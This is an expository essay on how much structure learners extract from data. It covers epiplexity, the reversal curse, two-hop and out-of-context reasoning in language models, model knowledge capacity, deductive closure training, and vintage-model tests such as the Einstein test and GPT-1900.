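A reasoner with unlimited computation already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and it is a problem for theories of knowledge because no real reasoner has it. Ordinary probability theory assumes it. The rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a reasoner who obeys them is certain that 1009 divides 1,022,117 before doing any arithmetic. Such a reasoner learns nothing from seeing the division or any other proof, so the theory cannot represent what a mathematician learns from reading one.

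No computer, however large or fast, could derive every implication of human knowledge and store the results.

Any statement A implies "A or B" for every B, so it has infinitely many implications. A program can still list them one at a time by checking whether each possible string of symbols is a valid proof. Every implication eventually appears on the list, but a statement that has not appeared yet may still appear later, so waiting never shows that a statement does not follow.

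No procedure can determine, for every statement, whether it follows from a body of knowledge, provided the knowledge includes enough arithmetic to describe computer programs and proves nothing false about them. We could use such a procedure to find out whether any program p eventually stops, by checking whether the statement "program p eventually stops" follows from the knowledge. If p stops, a record of its run is a proof, so the statement follows. If p never stops, the statement is false and does not follow. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, because one could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

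This also means that no computable formula based on a statement's length can give a safe limit on how long to search for a proof. If one existed, we could search for that long and, if we found nothing, conclude that the statement has no proof. For any computable limit, some provable statements have only proofs that exceed it.

Human text also contradicts itself, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. One therefore has to weigh its claims by probability, but Solomonoff induction, the standard ideal method for doing so, is also incomputable. Even a perfect list of what the text implies would consist mostly of trivial statements such as "A or B", where A is already known. The important questions for a model are how much it can extract from data with a fixed budget, and whether computing on the data can increase that amount.

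### Epiplexity

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and New York University proposed a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, excluding randomness that the learner cannot predict.

The definition is based on a familiar idea, that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest total description. A description has two parts: a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the bits needed to pin down the actual data given those probabilities. Let T be a limit on running time. Among programs that finish within T steps, P* is the one that minimises

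|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data X. Then

- epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Suppose the data are a million bits long. A 100-bit program that treats them as coin flips leaves all million bits unexplained, for a total of 1,000,100. A 50,000-bit program that captures some patterns leaves 700,000 bits unexplained, for a total of 750,000. A 400,000-bit program that captures a few more leaves 600,000, for a total of 1,000,000. If these are the only candidates, the second has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. With a larger time limit T, a slow but short program may become eligible and have a lower total than all three.

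Each program must be able both to give the probability of any data and to generate samples within the time limit. Without the second requirement, the definition would treat factoring as easy, because a program can give two primes a probability of 1, given their product, by multiplying them and checking the result against that product, even if it cannot find the primes itself.

Pseudorandom numbers are the clearest test of the definition. A cryptographic generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from coin flips. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography assumes they do. If a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is still at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that for efficient learners the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, while the epiplexity stays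 close to a small constant. So computation can create apparent randomness that contains almost nothing to learn.

Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, reached a compatible result with a different argument. If an efficiently computable distribution fits the generator's output at least as well as pure noise does, and gives no string too small a probability, it must be almost identical to pure noise. A model trained on such output therefore can't learn even a little of the hidden rule.

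### Reading it off a training run

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. They describe the training process rather than store every weight, which would badly overstate the number of bits because a large network can learn very little from training.

Their simpler estimate, called prequential coding, needs only the loss curve. At each step i, record the model's surprise at a new batch of data before training on it, then subtract the surprise of the finished model at the same batch:

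|P| ≈ Σ (log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_final(Z_i))

This is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. If loss falls in a straight line from 6 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays flat, the area is a million bits. The area is large only when the loss falls substantially over many tokens. It is almost zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls right away.

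The estimate is a heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not give an upper bound on the difference, and the implied program may not run within the time limit.

Requential coding, the stricter method, uses a teacher and a student. The teacher is usually a series of checkpoints from a model trained on the real data. At each step the student trains on tokens sampled from the teacher. Imagine a sender who wants a receiver to rebuild the student exactly. Both hold the same student so far, and any typical sample from the teacher will do for the next step, so the sender pays only for the disagreement between the two models:

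|P| ≈ Σ KL(teacher_i ‖ student_i)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's samples using the student's probabilities. It is zero where the student agrees with the teacher. The KL-based estimate gives an explicit description of the student with a known running time, but takes two to ten times as long to compute as the simpler estimate. The simpler estimate usually came out several times larger, but the two mostly ranked datasets in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular number of bits.

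### Structure from simple rules

The first apparent paradox in Finzi and colleagues' paper is the one above: deterministic processing cannot add information, yet people and models learn from its results. They tested it on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and three of them served for the experiment:

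| Rule | What a cell does at each step | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | low | low |
| 30 | takes its left neighbour's state, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | very high | almost none |
| 54 | keeps its own state, flipped if either neighbour is on | medium | high |

Language models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the same row 48 steps later. They quickly learned rule 15, which is trivial because the 48 flips cancel out and the row only shifts by 48 places. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, the loss fell slowly and kept falling with more compute, because the rule produces moving patterns that a model can learn to recognise and track.

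Rules 30 and 54 are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Program length and computation therefore do not determine how much there is to learn from the output. Finzi and colleagues advise makers of synthetic data to avoid transformations with simple, fast inverses. This advice is sensible but not sufficient, because rule 30 is hard to reverse and the models still learned nothing from it.

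*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, adds the qualification that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse if the learner also has the simulator's code. Without the code, the learner has to discover the output's regularities itself. Synthetic data from a known program are therefore most useful to a learner that does not have the program or lacks the compute to run it.

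### The same games in a different order

In classical information theory, X followed by Y contains as much information as Y followed by X, so the order of the data makes no difference. But Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors would be much easier to continue if each line gave the primes first. Finzi and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind exists for any one-way permutation, meaning a reversible scrambling that is easy to compute and hard to undo. It follows that if an efficient model predicts well in the easy direction, its predictions in the two directions must be inconsistent with Bayes' theorem.

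The chess experiment is less extreme. The researchers made two datasets from Lichess games. One gave the moves of each game followed by the final position, and the other reversed the order. Working out the position from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, while working out the moves from the position requires reconstructing how a game could have got there. They trained models of 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of text, read one character at a time.

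The games were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity when the position came first. The difference disappeared at small compute budgets, probably because small models learned only surface statistics that both orders share.

The researchers then trained a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 further examples of two new tasks. Both reached about the same accuracy on hard chess puzzles. The model that had seen positions first did significantly better at judging which side was ahead, in nine grades from clearly lost to clearly won. So rearranging the same records, with no new games, gave a model a better grasp of chess positions, though the puzzle results show that this does not necessarily help with every task.

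### When the predictor must learn more than the generator

The third paradox concerns the belief that a model can at best match the process that produced its data. Yudkowsky argued against this belief with his list of factored numbers, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2019 about murder mysteries. The author may choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the name has to work back from the clues.

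Finzi and colleagues built a small version by running rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hiding up to five cells of the starting row from the model. With five hidden cells, there are 32 possible starting rows. The model's best strategy is to start with all of them as candidates and rule some out as it sees the result cell by cell, which the program that made the data never had to do. The model's loss reached the level that this strategy gives. The compute needed to reach it grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the epiplexity grew as well.

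An easier task used Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before. Models received a table of these probabilities for eight symbols, with some symbols' entries removed, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. They first learned to use the remaining entries. Later they learned to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, and reached the theoretical minimum loss. The program that generated the data did no such estimation, because it used the full table. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all entries were missing, because a model then needs both skills.

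Emergence can also make prediction require a longer program than the one that generated the data. In Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid follow a few simple rules, and shapes called gliders move across it. An observer who can run the rules fast enough can predict the grid without the concept of a glider, but one who can't has to learn the kinds of shape, their speeds, and what happens when they collide, which takes a much longer program.

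The researchers looked for this with rule 54, now run for 64 steps. Some models predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows four steps apart. At first the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose with compute, apparently because they were learning more patterns. Past a certain budget, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably found the simple rule and started applying it.

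Some of what we call knowledge therefore substitutes for computation. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where the simple underlying program, if there is one, takes far too much computation to run. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence.

### AlphaZero

Chess has short rules and a short procedure for perfect play. In this procedure, called minimax, a player follows every line of play to the end, assumes that each side always picks its best move, and chooses accordingly. A player with unlimited computation would need only the rules and this procedure to play perfectly. But *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, puts the number of chess positions at about 10^47. Just looking at each one once, at 70 million a second, would take more than 10^31 years.

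AlphaZero instead used a feasible amount of computation. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses the network to look ahead, and so plays better than the network alone. The network then trains to match the search's choices and the results of the games, which makes the next round of search stronger. The rules decide who has won, so no information enters from outside. The same method worked for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and *Learning to Play* reports that AlphaZero was stronger than the rival programs in all three games.

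*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the AlphaZero preprint, reports that in chess AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won with almost nine hundred times fewer positions because its network was much better at identifying the ones that mattered. Self-play produced that judgement, which is stored in tens of millions of parameters.

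AlphaZero added no information in the classical sense, since everything in its network follows from the rules and a short training program. But it produced a great deal of new knowledge about chess for any player who could exist. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to illustrate epiplexity but did not measure its epiplexity. It is also a very favourable case, because the rules of chess determine the answer to every question about the game.

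### How much structure text holds, and what the number leaves out

Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable pixel detail. This fits the observation that pretraining on text helps with many more tasks than pretraining on images.

They also derived a formula for larger datasets from scaling laws. With an unlimited model size, epiplexity levels off at

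S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

where D is the number of tokens, and β and D₀ describe how loss falls with data. With their constants for text, a trillion tokens give about 9 × 10^10 bits, or 11 gigabytes, which is around 3% of the total information. Ten times as much text gives only about five times as much structure. These figures rest on the simpler estimate, so they may be several times too high. Like the scaling law behind them, they describe the standard way of training networks and not an ideal reasoner.

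The main limitation Finzi and colleagues state is that epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, not whether that structure is useful for a given task. For example, if a corpus repeats the same telephone directory often enough, the shortest description of the corpus includes a copy of the directory, and every arbitrary digit counts as structure. A model trained on that corpus would have learned a lot, but almost none of it would help with anything else.

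There is still little evidence that the measure can guide the choice of training data. In one comparison, a method that favours data on which loss is falling fastest produced a better 1.3-billion-parameter model than ordinary sampling, and the data it selected also had higher estimated epiplexity. But its inventors designed the method for other reasons, and Finzi and colleagues measured the epiplexity afterwards. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that a practical obstacle is that neither estimate gives a signal for each batch that takes little compute and that a model could train on directly.

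The proof that data with high epiplexity exist, which again assumes one-way functions, guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length. Estimates for text are far higher, so the claim that text holds gigabytes of structure depends entirely on estimates from trained networks and on how well the researchers tuned those networks.

Epiplexity also does not distinguish truth from falsehood. A simulator with the wrong laws of physics can produce data as rich in structure as one with the right laws, and a model could use a great deal of computation to learn either. No amount of simulated data made from the original text can establish which laws are right if the text itself does not.

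## How much of what their data imply do current models draw out?

Epiplexity measures how much structure a network absorbs, but a network can absorb a fact and still be unable to use what follows from it. Researchers test this by inventing facts, so that no earlier text can contain the answer, then teaching them to a model and asking about a consequence. On inferences of about the same difficulty, scores range from zero to nearly perfect, depending mostly on how the model was given the facts.

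Current models can usually combine facts that are in their context, the text they read before answering. They can usually also combine memorised facts if they are allowed to write out the steps. They often fail when they have to answer from memory without writing out the steps.

### Why training on a fact can leave out its consequences

Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time". That makes the film more likely after the name, since a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A reasoner who followed Bayes' theorem could not stop there:

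P(name | film) = P(film | name) × P(name) / P(film)

By Bayes' rule, if P(film | name) rises a hundredfold while P(name) and P(film) stay the same, P(name | film) must also rise a hundredfold. But a network's probabilities don't have to satisfy this rule, because the network computes the two conditional probabilities from different inputs and the training step only has to raise the first.

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* that ordinary training makes the statements in the data probable, but not necessarily their logical consequences. Deriving those consequences takes additional reasoning, which a training step does not include. If a fact is rare, deriving its consequences may not help the model predict any other document in the data.

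### The reversal curse

The best-known demonstration dates from 2023 and used an older model. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts always gave the name first, and others always gave the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, as a hint that facts can be reversed.

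When questions followed the order of the training data, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time. When questions reversed that order, it scored 0.1% or less and gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Yet the same model scored 100% when the researchers put a fact in the prompt and asked for its reverse.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of real celebrities. It named 79% of them correctly, but when asked for the child of each parent it had named, it gave the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. GPT-4's training to protect people's privacy may have lowered the second score, though Llama-1 models without such training showed a similar gap. These models are at least three years old, so the numbers are a poor guide to current frontier models.

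Models' failure to infer reversed facts comes from how they are trained, since the text implies those facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, against 0% for Llama, which only predicts the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversals. The researchers argue that even trillions of tokens don't remove the problem, because most facts appear rarely.

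In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity dataset or put the whole dataset in its context. On reversed questions, the model scored near 100% with the dataset in context and near zero after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always preferred names it had been trained to give as answers. This preference explains part of the failure and could hide some knowledge of the reversed facts.

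Isolated facts are also an unusually hard case. Lampinen and colleagues built a second dataset from 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing the words with nonsense so that the model could not recognise them. Here, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because other sentences supported them. For example, a model that has never read "eagles are birds" may still have read that eagles have wings. Most well-covered subjects in real text have this kind of support, so the celebrity test probably exaggerates the problem for them. Putting the documents in the model's context still worked better overall, but it hardly helped with categories that had only one fact in the documents. The experiments used a single model, and the nonsense words may have made the tasks harder.

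### Two facts from separate documents

Abreu and colleagues' model did poorly on questions that joined facts from two simulated experts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) found that larger, general-purpose models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed more completely.

Researchers invented 693 sets of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and put the two facts in separate training documents. For 450 sets, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. The test used the other 243 sets. The models recalled the single facts very well, and they could usually answer the combined questions if they wrote out the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

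Balesni and colleagues tested two explanations. A language model processes its input in a fixed sequence of layers, so it must look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If the facts were in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so random placement could not explain a score at chance level. Forcing the facts into the right order didn't help, and neither did training a middle layer to represent the spouse.

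They suspect that the two facts use different representations of Hay. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer from the first fact and to respond to "Hay" in a question from the second. Without written steps, the internal signal for producing the name may not work for looking up facts about it. Writing the name turns it back into ordinary input.

The models did better when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. Success with a shared document is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the model can learn a direct association between Russ and the city. A better test combined an invented fact with a real one, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala" and the name of Scala's creator. Across 17 datasets of this kind, Llama 3 8B recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the combined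 questions without writing out intermediate steps. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have answered about 65%, so it drew roughly a third of the available inferences.

Balesni and colleagues do not know why one real fact makes such a difference. One possibility is that Scala appears many times in pretraining text, both as an answer and as a subject, so the model may learn a representation that works in both roles.

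Some models trained in 2026 still have this weakness, even when they don't need to remember anything. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), part of a series of controlled experiments, describes a prompt with three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about one of those others. Guessing is right 33.3% of the time. When models had to answer directly, none reliably beat guessing, not even models with 8 billion parameters pretrained on a trillion tokens of good public text. The largest runs showed early signs of the ability, but most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt.

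Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, likewise found that distracting statements can lower language models' accuracy to chance. When they trained a small three-layer network on the task, its accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped to 100%. This suggests that the obstacle is often too little training pressure rather than the network's design. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) also supports this, since a method that trains the intermediate steps directly came close to the accuracy of written reasoning on two-step questions.

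Frontier models now usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which largely avoids the problem when the question indicates which facts to look up. It is clear from "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" that the model must first identify the spouse, but nothing in a question about treatments for Raynaud's syndrome points to fish oil.

### Evidence spread over thousands of sentences

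Models can also infer facts that no sentence in their training data states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and places with names such as "City 50337", one of which was Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them with memorised figures.

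When asked afterwards which city the number stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. They also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The food question takes two steps, from the number to the country and from the country to its food. The models had learned the second fact in pretraining, as in Balesni and colleagues' successful test.

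In another task, the models were trained on individual coin flips and had to judge whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were bad at stating the probability, but in 22 of 24 cases the researchers could tell which coin a GPT-3.5 model had trained on by looking at the probabilities it gave to the two answers. So the models had learned more from the flips than their answers showed.

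The reversal curse is compatible with this result because training draws out an implication when doing so lowers the loss often enough. Treating City 50337 as Paris lowers the loss on thousands of training sentences. Nothing in the celebrity dataset rewards the model for learning to produce a name from a description when it has only seen the name come first.

This may also explain why Treutlein and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the context, while Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite. Fine-tuning adds up small adjustments from thousands of noisy measurements, whereas a context is better suited to combining a few exact statements. The comparison also somewhat favored fine-tuning, since GPT-3.5 could fit only 200 examples in its context at a time and could not write out its reasoning.

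The inference was unreliable and used a lot of data. The models trained on about 5,000 examples per city, although three exact distances are enough to fix a point on a globe. Noise raises the number needed, and Treutlein and colleagues had not tried to keep the number of examples small. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability grows with scale, though the two models may differ in other ways. The hidden facts were simple, and the datasets contained little besides evidence for them. Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, allow harder tests.

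Models can also detect how reliable a source is. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models learned more from sources whose claims agreed with other training examples than from those whose claims did not.

### Good orbits, wrong forces

A model may predict its data almost perfectly without finding the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a network of 109 million parameters to predict planets' positions in 10 million solar systems simulated with Newton's laws. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

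Then they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A model that had worked out Newton's law should need few examples for this, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The model predicted the forces poorly. To see what rule it was following, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. The program found a different wrong law each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from every sample.

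The test was partly unfair because it asked for the force on each planet, which is proportional to the planet's mass, and even an ideal reasoner could not have worked out most of the masses from the orbits. A light planet's path hardly depends on its mass, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. A planet's mass does affect how much its sun wobbles, but the data recorded positions only to within 0.014 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and Jupiter moves our Sun by only about 0.01 units from side to side. Acceleration would have been a better target than force.

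Having to guess the mass doesn't explain the missing dependence on distance. The data included positions, so a model that knew the law would still have predicted forces that fall with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb. They also cite earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network that then recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data. The data can therefore be enough for a learner with the right starting assumptions.

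Results from the board game Othello suggest what such rules of thumb contain. Vafa and colleagues took a model that had learned to predict the moves of a million games and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. The model had kept the information it needed to predict legal moves but lost some other details of the board.

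These results show that very low loss is weak evidence that a model has found the simplest explanation of its data. But the networks were small and had seen only orbits or only games, so the results don't show that a large language model, which has read physics textbooks, fails in the same way.

### How much a model can store

A model can also store only a limited number of facts, whether stated or inferred. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit by training networks from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They had picked each attribute at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained.

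According to the longer version by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), there were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study and 263 employers. With the pronoun but not the name, that comes to about 48 bits per person, or about 480 million bits for ten million people.

The networks could store about 2 bits per parameter, so these biographies would need about 240 million parameters. The limit was nearly the same across network sizes and designs. At this rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in Wikipedia and textbooks in English. Their estimate depends on a rough guess about how much knowledge the 20 billion words in those sources contain.

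The networks needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact, in varied wording, to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, networks given 100 exposures stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of two. The networks learned to prioritize the marked text without being told that it was useful.

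Repetition matters in ordinary pretraining as well. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) describes a score that predicts, before training, which facts a model will recall. The score combines model size with how often the two halves of a fact occur in the same paragraph, relative to chance. For models of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, it correlated strongly with accuracy on 12,468 facts, with an R² above 0.84. For example, a model would recall the location of Nvidia's headquarters more easily than Apple's, because the word "Apple" appears in many unrelated contexts.

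Storage is therefore unlikely to limit large models on common knowledge. But models lose much of what the text states about rare facts before they can infer anything from it. A model would probably retain little of the one letter about the town bridge, for example. Storing a consequence as a separate fact also uses capacity that a model would save by working the consequence out when needed.

### New learning or elicitation

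*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a way to tell whether fine-tuning that improves a model's score taught the model something new or elicited an ability it already had. The method measures how much information the model had to absorb from the fine-tuning data.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines the measure, excess description length, as the bits needed to encode the training answers one after another while the model learns from them, minus the bits needed to encode them with the finished model. This is close to Finzi and colleagues' area under the loss curve, applied to fine-tuning.

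Suppose a model starts at 1 bit of surprise per answer on yes-or-no questions and ends at 0.1 bits. If the drop comes after three examples, the excess is about 3 bits. If the surprise falls steadily over 100,000 examples, the excess is about 45,000 bits. The final performance is the same, but in the first case the model almost certainly had the ability already, since 3 bits are far too few to teach it. Training on random answers gives an excess near zero, because there is nothing general to learn from them.

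*Bits That Count* reports experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments confirmed that the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

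A low score on a first attempt can therefore greatly underestimate what a model extracted in pretraining. But this doesn't explain why the models failed in Balesni and colleagues' first experiment. Their 450 practised sets of facts should have been more than enough to elicit an ability to combine newly learned facts, if the models had one. The measure also can't show where an ability came from, since a few bits may elicit something that a model learned either from human text or from another model's outputs in the same corpus.

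### Training on the consequences

If models reason better from their context than from memory, they can work out the consequences of statements in their context and then train on the results. Akyürek and colleagues' version of this, Deductive Closure Training, starts from seed statements, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself.

1. The model writes statements that each seed implies and statements that contradict it.
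2. It estimates the probability that each statement, including the seed, is true.
3. The method picks the most probable set of true and false labels that is logically consistent.
4. The model trains on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the model assigns a 60% chance of being true to a seed statement, 20% to a second statement that the seed implies, and 90% to a third that contradicts the seed. If the seed is true, the second statement must be true and the third false, which gives a combined score of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the highest-scoring option is to label the second statement false and the third true, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The method therefore rejects the seed, even though the model rated it more likely true than false. When seeds come from a trusted source, the method fixes their labels as true.

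Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, using facts from the reversal-curse experiments:

| Facts in training | Original order, ordinary fine-tuning | Original order, Deductive Closure Training | Reversed, ordinary fine-tuning | Reversed, Deductive Closure Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | 95.3% | 87.9% | 2.2% | 48.3% |
| Person, then description | 83.7% | 81.3% | 3.7% | 10.7% |
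| Description, then person | 99.7% | 99.7% | 3.0% | 15.7% |

The model wrote the extra training text itself, so the improvement came from computation on facts it already had. The improvement was far from complete, partly because the general-purpose prompt did not ask for reversals specifically. The researchers also taught the model new facts and asked questions that combined them with other knowledge. With 10 new facts, accuracy rose from 0.7% to 30%, but with 1,000 it rose only from 4.1% to 15.4%.

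Without any outside statements, the method raised accuracy at judging factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Much of this gain did not depend on deduction, since training only on seeds that the model considered true raised it to 80%. The share of contradictory pairs in which the model accepted both claims also fell, from 34% to 19%. However, consistent statements can still be false, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that the method may entrench some errors.

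Lampinen and colleagues used a similar approach with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They had a model rephrase and reverse single sentences. They also had it read the whole training set and write out what followed from each document in light of the others. Fine-tuning on the original and added text raised accuracy on celebrity reversals to nearly 100%. On several tests, it worked better than putting all the documents in context. Developers who rewrite a corpus before training on it apply the same principle on a larger scale.

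A model can read a few thousand short documents together, but not a whole pretraining corpus. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, divided into documents of 1,000 tokens, contains 10 billion documents and about 5 × 10^19 pairs of documents. Using just one token per pair would take five million times as many tokens as the corpus contains. To draw inferences across documents, a model therefore needs a way to choose which ones to read together, and if it chooses poorly, it will miss most of the connections.

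## Can a model trained only on old text reach later discoveries?

Experiments with invented facts can test only small inferences. To test larger ones, researchers can train a model on text from before a chosen date and check whether it works out what people discovered afterwards. If it succeeds, the old text and computation were enough to make the discovery.

Researchers have to train such a vintage model from scratch. As Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*, telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1900 does not reliably remove what it knows about later years. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try the cheaper method of giving modern models landmark ideas as puzzles, without the field's technical terms. But a model that has read about a discovery may still recognise it.

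### The Einstein test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version of this experiment as a test for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities of a person. He suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Indian Institute of Science, *Fireside Chat* transcript, 2026). Hassabis thought today's systems clearly could not do this, and that success was "still a few years away".

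A more detailed proposal, known as the Einstein test, works like this:

1. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough that the system's developers do not know about in advance.
2. The committee collects what people knew before the breakthrough and keeps out everything later. The system learns from this collection alone.
3. The testers tell the system which problems scientists faced at the time, without pointing to the clue that turned out to matter.
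4. If the system asks for an experiment that was feasible at the time, the testers supply the result.

The system passes if it produces the historical theory or an equivalent or better one. It fails if it commits to a wrong answer or gives up. Supplying experimental results makes this a fairer test of the system as a scientist, but a pass would not show what the system could derive from its training data alone.

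The choice of cutoff date also changes what the test measures. Einstein published special relativity in 1905. In 1907 he added the idea that someone in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration, now called the equivalence principle. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would have both in its training data. It would still have to find the equations of general relativity, which took Einstein until November 1915, but it would not have to come up with the principle. Testing whether a model can come up with the principle requires a cutoff before 1907.

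### GPT-1900 and the photoelectric effect

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose an earlier cutoff for GPT-1900, a model in a project called Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes some of the prompts. One presented the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The energy of each electron depends on the light's colour. Brighter light only knocks out more electrons, whereas wave theory suggested it should also give each one more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light carries its energy in separate packets. GPT-1900 once answered that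 light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses.

The answer is very close to Einstein's, but it may have come from the old literature. In the 1890s, the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays were a rapid succession of independent pulses in the ether, the supposed medium for light. GPT-1900 may have applied this description to light. That would be a reasonable analogy, but pulses alone do not explain why colour matters. Einstein needed a further rule to explain that, which is that the energy of each packet is proportional to the light's frequency.

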